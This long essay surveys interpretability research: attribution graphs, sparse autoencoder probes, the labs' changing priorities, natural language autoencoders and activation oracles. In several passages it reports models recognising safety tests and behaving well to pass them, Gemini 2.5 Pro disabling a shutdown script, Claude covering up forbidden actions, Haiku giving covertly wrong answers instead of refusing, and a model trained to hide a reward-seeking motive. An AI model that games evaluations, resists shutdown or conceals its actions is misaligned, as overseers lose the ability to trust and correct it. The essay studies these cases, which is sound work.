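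The question "how did you get that?" is also ambiguous. A person who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 might respond with a derivation, because the listener probably wants a reason to believe the answer. Haiku's reply may similarly be a decent justification of its answer but a poor description of how it computed it.

The graph also doesn't prove that Haiku did no carrying, because it leaves out part of the computation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Linear probes could read them from the activations, but interventions rarely controlled them. In 64 pairs of sums where reversing one carry should change a single digit of the answer, the best method produced the predicted answer 12.5% of the time, and copying activations directly from one sum to the other never did. Dalton notes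 that earlier research on addition had not found a mechanism that changes a digit and updates the carry correctly. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely independent circuits for each digit and concluded that something else in the model probably handles the carries. A model could hold carry information in a form that current methods miss, though none of this shows that Haiku carries.

Haiku explained its answer only after giving it, so the explanation cannot have contributed to the answer. Dalton also studied sums in which Olmo wrote out its working before answering. In the fully trained version, blocking the model's attention to a written carry step changed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to comparable random passages. If Haiku had written "carry the 1" before "95", those words might well have contributed to the answer.

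### How much of the model the graph covers

The addition example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and say the selection is biased by what their tools can detect.

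One problem is that the replacement model only partly reproduces the original. In tests on a small 18-layer research model, not Haiku, the replacement model without corrections chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, which is roughly the share of the variation in the MLPs' outputs that its features missed. Whatever the features miss goes into the error nodes. In one example, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

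Two models can also produce the same output by different means. Across many prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The replacement model predicted the effects of an intervention reasonably well one layer later, but its errors compounded over further layers. The researchers tended to change whole groups of features at once and report the layer where the change had the largest effect, so their interventions are good evidence that a group of features matters but weaker evidence for each arrow in the diagram.

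The labels depend on human judgement, and Ameisen and colleagues report their own mistakes. From text examples alone, they first took a feature for "6 plus 9" to be a feature for "the sum ends in 5". They could correct this by plotting the feature over all 10,000 sums, but they point out that nobody can plot every case for the many kinds of refusal.

Anthropic's summary of the papers, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, reports that this analysis takes a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. *ADAG* (2026) tries to automate the work by having software group the components of a graph and write the descriptions.

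### Repeating the work on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the addition study on Haiku, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's parameters. They can apply the method to open models with *circuit-tracer*, free software from Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025). *CLT-Forge* (2026), another free library, was used to train a cross-layer transcoder for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters in 17 hours on eight GPUs. The transcoder's scores were similar to those of closed versions. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to an image generator, FLUX.1.

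A good way to check the method is to apply it where researchers already know the mechanism. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using GPT-2 Small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire's replacement model matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time, and its graph contained sensible features that favoured larger numbers. But the transcoder didn't quite reproduce the known mechanism, because some of these features favoured the same years whatever the starting year was. For example, a feature could promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790.

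Two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that transcoders are necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used plain neurons to repeat another of Anthropic's examples. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku had appeared to work out Texas first and then Austin. They traced the same question through Llama 3.1 8B, found 257 influential neurons, and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way. This is encouraging for the original finding, because a different model and a different unit of analysis gave much the same result. Using neurons also avoids error nodes, because neurons are part of the model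 and don't have to be reconstructed.

Ameisen and colleagues found transcoders clearly better than neurons. Arora and colleagues reply that this comparison simply switched off weakly active neurons, and that neurons do much better with an improved method of calculating influence.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features were close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies typically accounted for around half or more of all feature activity. Most of the other features depended on the random numbers used to start training. Two training runs of a million-feature transcoder had only about 22,000 features in common, and about half of those were copies of neurons. It is hard to argue that a feature belongs to the model if it disappears when someone retrains the transcoder.

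Shabalin and Piotrowski's results for addition are more reassuring. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching features in three transcoders, and removing these features' contributions cut accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%. So features for arithmetic can correspond to something the model uses. But the connections between distant layers may not reflect the original model. In two open cross-layer transcoders, the features that relied most on such connections resembled neurons least, which the researchers take as preliminary evidence of this problem. Haiku's addition graph came from a transcoder of the same type, though a much larger one that they could not test.

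I would therefore put more trust in the two kinds of information, size and last digit, than in the exact route between them.

### Wrong answers after a harmful request

The graph also can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another, because it takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traced the answer to features that respond to the text after "(B)", but didn't show why the model picked that option over the others.

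In November 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this kind of choice with 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly (*Circuits Updates*, 2025). They then put a statement of harmful intent before each question. For example, a user might say that he wants to ruin his neighbour's lawn and then ask which of two products kills grass. Accuracy fell to 48.1%, as Haiku gave the wrong letter instead of refusing.

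To find out why, the researchers analysed the attention scores themselves. In an attention head, one of several attention operations that run in parallel in each layer, the current token has a list of numbers called a query and each earlier token has one called a key. The head attends more to a token when its key matches the query:

score = q · k

Features contribute to both the query and the key, so the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. On an ordinary question, a feature for needing an answer pairs with a feature for "correct answer" and raises the score of the right option. After a harmful statement, a feature called "refuse and redirect" pairs with features that detect harm and lowers the score. This effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. The right option often lost its advantage, and the head passed on the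 wrong letter.

Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%, which is strong evidence that the feature plays a causal role. The rest of the account is less certain. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option should also have helped, but did so only inconsistently. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers ask readers to treat the study as they would preliminary results presented at a lab meeting.

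The figures fit interference between two mechanisms better than a model deliberately giving wrong answers, although they can't rule out something more deliberate on some of the questions. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, which is some evidence that the model had identified the right answer. But its score of 48.1% is about what guessing between two options would give, and a model that reliably chose the wrong answer on purpose would score close to zero. The version of Haiku from before its training as an assistant got every question right, so the behaviour probably arose, or at least came into use, during that later training.

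The man with the lawn would need to know only that his opening sentence made the answer unreliable. The name of the feature would be of little use to him. He could discover the problem by asking again in a new chat without that sentence, much as the council officer could test an answer by changing a figure in the file.

But he would first need a reason to suspect the answer, and a bare "A" gives him none. The same goes for someone with a legitimate purpose whose wording sounds threatening. All 129 statements expressed harmful intent, so the study doesn't show how often such people are affected. Anthropic could use the finding to help them, for instance by training the model to refuse openly, or by displaying a warning when the "refuse and redirect" feature is active. With an open refusal, both users would know that they hadn't received a real answer. If a warning explained the cause, the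 man with the lawn would also know which sentence to leave out next time.

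## Why two research teams narrowed their aims

The addition graph was part of a much larger project. Researchers at several companies hoped to reverse-engineer language models completely, by breaking each model into understandable parts and showing how those parts produce everything it does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal to a highly precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team dropped that goal during 2025, and Anthropic's team moved its main effort elsewhere over the following year. Both teams had worked heavily with sparse autoencoders, the networks that split activations into features, but a practical test led DeepMind's team to doubt them.

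### Detecting harmful requests

Nobody knows a model's "true" features, so researchers cannot check an autoencoder's features against a list of right answers. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a way round this. They picked a task that does have right answers, which was to tell from a model's activations whether a user's request had a harmful purpose. The model was Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They compared an ordinary linear probe with a sparse probe, which reads only a small set S of k features instead of the whole activation vector:

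p = σ(Σ_{i∈S} wᵢfᵢ + b)

The team expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe can use any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples it is trained on. The team reasoned that a probe with only a few features would have to rely on the concepts that matter most, such as danger or violence.

The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreaks, texts designed to get round a model's safety training, to some harmful requests. They also made harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar data came from other collections and used jailbreaks and harmless instructions not seen in training, such as to repeat the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 further examples of the same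 kind, and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

The team scored each probe by how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both sets of familiar examples and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the sparse probe did almost perfectly on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

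The researchers also fitted a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Its score was only 0.002 lower than the original probe's on familiar examples, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that the probe needed to classify the unfamiliar examples.

The features were useful before the comparison began. In an early version of the data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. It separated them well because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such giveaways, which probably helped the linear probe too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found flaws like this with simpler methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising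 results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative. Their study supports DeepMind's, although the two share authors, including Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team.

### Was it a fair test?

Smith and colleagues could not say why the features did worse. The autoencoder might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. It might have learned accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, in which case nothing would make a sparse probe favor the meaningful ones. Or "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not solve the problem.

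Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, based his objection on that last possibility. He argued that if a perfect autoencoder could also fail, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they use few concepts, and provides little evidence about autoencoders. He thinks that in a fairer test, a person would read the features' labels and exclude the features a classifier should not use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender features without needing data that separated gender from profession. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, which makes the result less impressive.

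His objection is a good one against the sparse probes, but it doesn't apply to the reconstruction test, in which the probe could use everything the autoencoder had kept. Nanda replied in the same exchange that more than one experiment had changed his mind. He said autoencoders had also disappointed on other tasks, such as making a model forget something, and researchers kept finding defects in the features. The successes seemed niche to him, and if the technique were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

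Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but to keep them as a tool for exploring data and puzzling behaviour. They were also pessimistic about transcoders, the related networks used to build the Haiku graphs.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The team explained its wider change of direction in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team says it now starts from problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. For each problem, it chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that would show progress on the real problem. It then tries the simplest methods first. The team answers the question of whether this amounts to giving up with "In a strictly technical sense yes". Robert Wiblin, who interviewed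 Nanda, reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead".

They most regret how they measured success. For much of 2024 they tried to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features. The reconstruction error fell, but nobody could say how low it had to go before the features became trustworthy. Larger autoencoders kept capturing concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, and there was no sign that the error would disappear.

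Other obstacles come from the models themselves. When researchers switch off one component, others may compensate. This is called self-repair, and it can lead researchers to underestimate what the component normally does. Modern models also write long chains of thought, use software tools and respond to the results, so an explanation of one pass through the layers covers very little of the process.

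Two cases persuaded the team that partial understanding can be enough. In one case, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and the model misbehaved in 0% of the existing tests. But the model often recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers at Anthropic computed a direction in the activations that represented being tested and subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it directly caused some of the bad behaviour, but they think this is unlikely.

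In the second case, the team did not need access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read its chain of thought and concluded that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Palisade, another research organisation, later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation does not cover every model that resists shutdown.

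These results are only partial explanations. The Sonnet experiment showed that recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, but not how the model recognised one. A linear probe explains even less. Marks argues that a probe used only to classify requests is not an interpretability technique, because nobody examines the direction it finds. A company could use such a probe to identify a request as probably harmful, but the result would not give the user any reason for the verdict.

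A critic commented on the post that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Nanda and colleagues accept this might be true and say their own team disagrees about it. They want some researchers to keep following their curiosity, but believe too many already do.

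### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who had co-written both papers on Haiku, announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). He writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of models fully, but over the past year had shifted towards work likely to improve safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

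He gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's text may miss more. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced it. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect the way future models behave.

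Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is proving tractable. One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An alert can therefore justify a closer look, but the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

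Nanda and colleagues use a proxy task to guide most projects from early on, but they report that Lindsey's team explores an interesting behaviour freely, sometimes for a month or two, and uses an objective task mainly as a final check. Both teams' decisions to narrow their aims also depend on timing. Nanda and colleagues think that artificial general intelligence could arrive within two to five years, in which case a complete explanation that took twenty years would come too late to help. Someone who expects slower progress could accept all their evidence and still choose the more ambitious programme.

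### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even with unlimited time, researchers might find more than one explanation that passes their tests. Consider the logical function "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could compute it in either of these ways:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two procedures agree on all four possible inputs, so researchers cannot tell from the network's answers which one it uses. They would hope to find out by looking inside the network, since the procedures have different intermediate steps.

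Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks that had learned simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. One common strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then work out what each piece does. Another is to start from a possible algorithm, look for places in the network that hold its intermediate results, and then test those places with interventions.

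Neither strategy led to a unique answer. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the intervention test, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

Interventions are still useful despite this result, because many explanations fail them. But the result means that a successful intervention supports an explanation without ruling out its rivals. A careful study should therefore search for other explanations that fit equally well, then look for a new experiment for which they predict different results. In a large model, nobody can list all the candidates, so the search will always be incomplete. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria.

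The choice between rival explanations doesn't always matter in practice. If two explanations of how a model adds numbers predict the same mistakes, a user can rely on either. But the grant applicant would care a great deal if one explanation of why she was refused involved her surname and an equally well-supported one involved only her income.

### Convincing features in untrained models

Another criticism concerns the labels on features. A model can have millions of features, so researchers often ask a language model to write the labels and then grade them. The language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other texts. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values.

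In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of scoring to language models with random parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of these models and of ordinary trained ones, and the features from both received similar scores. A model with random parameters has learned nothing about language, so a high score alone cannot show that a feature represents something the model learned.

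One likely reason is that the text itself has structure. Even in a random network, the same word enters as the same vector each time, so a feature can respond reliably to the word "bank". The description "the word bank" is correct and scores well, but it describes the input more than the model.

The obvious control is to repeat the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the model and count only what the trained model adds. Intervening on a feature is a further safeguard. When Anthropic's researchers swapped Haiku's addition features, the year it predicted changed, which a good label alone could not have caused.

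Average interpretability scores can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder with a great many features for particular pairs of words and a few unintelligible features that do nearly all the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses artificial data built from known features, which removes the uncertainty about which features are true. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This can happen because a feature that blends two concepts may reconstruct the data well whenever the two occur together. The result is strong evidence against using reconstruction as the main measure of success, as DeepMind's team regretted doing.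 It is harder to judge how closely the artificial data resembles a real model's activations.

### The case for complete explanation

Four days after DeepMind's post, Leo Gao of OpenAI responded to the general retreat from ambitious aims. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives his personal opinion that researchers should still try to understand neural networks fully. He compares the pragmatic approach to finding a software fault by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout reveals little, and together they can suggest a misleading picture. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the running program directly, often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks researchers will need something similar for questions they cannot settle from a model's behaviour, such as whether it is pretending to cooperate.

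He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. If developers do not know why a safety method works, they will not know when it is about to stop working. A comment on his post adds that optimising a model against a monitor makes the model more likely to hide what the monitor looks for. Developers who understood the cause of a problem could correct it at its source, and might be harder to fool.

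Gao's best evidence comes from his own team's work. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., November 2025) describes how the team trained small language models to be easier to explain, instead of decomposing the activations of an existing model. During training, they forced most of the weights, the numbers that connect a model's components, to be zero. Each component therefore has few connections, which researchers can follow.

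To find a circuit, the team removed as many components as possible while the model could still do a particular task. One task might be to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit would need to detect the opening mark, carry that information forward and produce the matching mark. Across the team's tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted text about as well.

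The researchers then did the reverse, removing only the circuit, and performance on the tasks collapsed. This partly answers Méloux and colleagues, because a separate circuit for the same task would have preserved performance. It does not show that the researchers have interpreted each part of the circuit correctly.

Gao cites a well-known 2022 study that explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and he says a person can often fully understand such a circuit in a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model.

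People do not use these small sparse models, and a clear circuit in one does not show how Claude or Gemini does the same task. Gao and colleagues propose bridges, which are simple mathematical maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. They train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a computation can begin in one model and continue in the other. The ordinary model might still take different steps from the sparse one between the points where the bridges connect them.

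Gao admits that neurons picked at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated, and that full understanding might not be possible. He next wants to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and hopes researchers could learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that models of this kind will become cheap enough to compete with the leading ones.

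### What would count as progress

Gao wants tests of how completely an explanation accounts for a model. In one test, researchers replace the real activity of the model's features with the activity predicted by their written explanations, then check whether the model still works as well. In another, called causal scrubbing, they swap in activity from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. If the model's behaviour changes, the explanation is incomplete. Gao says that every existing method currently scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. He takes this as a sign that the field can still make plenty of measurable progress, though a sceptic could see it as a reason to work on something else.

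Nanda and colleagues want an explanation to help with a task that someone could describe without mentioning features or circuits. One example is a game in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. Another is predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. They would welcome a complicated method from the ambitious programme if it did better than simple methods on such tasks. But success on a task can be misleading too. In the hidden-goal game, the investigators had access to the training data, and some solutions amounted to a clever search for the suspicious documents.

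The two positions conflict most directly over approximation error. Gao would count a closer match between explanation and model as progress in itself, while Nanda and colleagues would first ask what it lets anyone do. A critic in the comments on Gao's post doubts that the ambitious standard is attainable, because being certain of even one answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that might make the answer wrong. The critic also asks what would separate Gao's programme from the pragmatic one if Gao settled for answers that are merely more reliable.

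The two teams would still run different experiments first. A team following Gao would spend the next year making small models fully understandable, while one following Nanda would spend it studying the misbehaviour of current models. Either programme would gain a strong argument if researchers used a circuit to correctly predict a failure in a widely used model that neither a linear probe nor the model's written reasoning had indicated.

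## Turning a model's internal activity into text

Reading an attribution graph takes an expert hours, and a linear probe detects only the property its builder trained it to detect. The natural language autoencoder, one of the tools behind Anthropic's change of priorities, instead produces a few short paragraphs of English about a single activation. Such a tool is hard to train because nobody knows the correct description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore test whether another model can rebuild the activation from the description.

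### Into words and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. One copy, the target, is the model under study. Researchers run it on some text and record its activation h for one token at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.

The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt containing an instruction to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the software substitutes h for the numbers that would normally represent that token. The verbaliser then writes a description z as it would any other text.

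The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and outputs R(z), its estimate of h. Training tries to make the average squared error small:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

E stands for the average over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbaliser writes for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

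FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.6 from h̄ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.6, or 0.75. The autoencoders for Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by supervised training, because the correct output for every description is h. The verbaliser has no correct descriptions to learn from, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions, gets a higher reward the closer R(z) is to h, and becomes more likely to use wording that got high rewards. It is also penalised for drifting far from its earlier way of writing.

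A description can score well on reconstruction without being readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore give the verbaliser and the reconstructor some initial training. They show Claude Opus 4.5 a snippet of text and ask it what a language model must be "thinking about" where the snippet ends. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. But Opus 4.5 sees only the snippet, not the activations, so the verbaliser first learns to describe a model's thoughts from another model's guesses about them.

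### One activation, followed into text

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers took the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The description of that activation identified humorous verse about an animal taking a carrot and repeatedly gave "rabbit" as the likely ending. It also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which was not in the prompt.

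To check whether the model was really planning to rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gave the direction for an intervention:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. When α was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and wrote, for example, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new endings made little sense.

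The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers put a formula rewarding even numbers in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, and then asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and intervened in the same way, odd answers became more common than after a random intervention of the same kind. The edit didn't name the kind of number the model should produce, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not appear to work through Anthropic's public interface.

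### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to investigate Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript where it answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian after Anthropic replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In four other transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions also mentioned that language before the answer began.

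The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This strongly supports the method's usefulness, because people could check the suspicion without trusting the descriptions.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result, and an attribution graph supported this. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it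 had planned to deceive anyone.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised safety tests without writing this down. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined, and its reasoning did not mention a test, but the verbaliser's description of one activation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this was, they took 50 random tokens from each response and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each. They counted a response as showing awareness of a test if a grading model found such awareness in any of the 50 descriptions.

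By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those the model's output never mentioned it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports 16% for a test of destructive coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The figure for real conversations on claude.ai was under 1%.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers made two kinds of changes and checked whether the measure responded as expected. It fell or stayed the same in all eleven sets of tests where they rewrote the prompts to look more like real requests. It rose in all six sets where they pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested.

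The measure is therefore useful for comparing tests, but the 26% does not mean that the model suspected a test on a quarter of the problems, because checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would probably have produced a higher figure. The measure can also miss obvious cases. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. The 50 tokens checked, out of several thousand in a response, often missed the passage where the model wrote this, and the descriptions of even the tokens next to that passage did not mention a test.

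### Looking for a hidden motive

The automated auditing benchmark has a known right answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, a program that grades answers during training, and to hide this. The model had learned of 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use various tools. It succeeded if it identified the motive behind the odd behaviour.

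Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of investigations when they had a natural language autoencoder. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder clearly improved the results, but at least 85% of the investigations that used it still failed.

The advantage also depended on what other tools the auditor had. When it could search the collection of documents that included the invented study, it often found the relevant documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder also did not help the auditor find significantly more of the individual odd behaviours.

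The scoring may have helped the autoencoder somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an earlier grading rubric gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to the rubric. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand to calibrate the new version. The change is reasonable, but it favours a tool that can produce a sentence naming the motive.

A more basic problem is that the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the fictitious study. When a description mentioned the study, the information could have come from the verbaliser's own parameters instead of the activation. This matters to someone who wants to know what the model was representing when it recommended chocolate, but not to an auditor who only wants to discover the motive.

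### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took a different approach. An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations together with a question, such as whether the text they came from is positive. The software adds each activation v to the oracle's own activation r at a placeholder token, after rescaling v to the same length as r:

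r → r + ‖r‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle learns from about a million questions with known answers. Some are about the instructions in a system prompt, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and some are about which words come just before or after the activations' position in a text.

One test used 20 models that researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The gap was smaller on another test, which involved secret instructions, where the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. In one of the three tests of this kind, simply prompting the model worked better than the oracle.

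Oracles take much less compute to train than natural language autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The reinforcement learning for an autoencoder on a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU hours. The autoencoder also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so using it on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

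A disadvantage of using an oracle is that someone has to think of the question. Nobody investigating the language switching would have had much reason to ask whether the model represented the user as Russian. The question can also prompt a guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simply rewording the questions raised or lowered the scores by up to 10%. Asked about a model's response to a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

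*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which produces only a ranked list of words and so cannot invent an explanation. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in an activation h would affect the model's final-layer vectors at the same token and later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The lens then scores every word in the vocabulary with softmax(W · norm(Jh)), where norm rescales the vector and W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final vector into scores. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the words near the top included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The basic version covers only words that are single tokens. The reader also has to interpret the list. If "fake" ranks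 near the top, for example, the reader must work out what, if anything, the model treated as fake.

### How a false statement survives training

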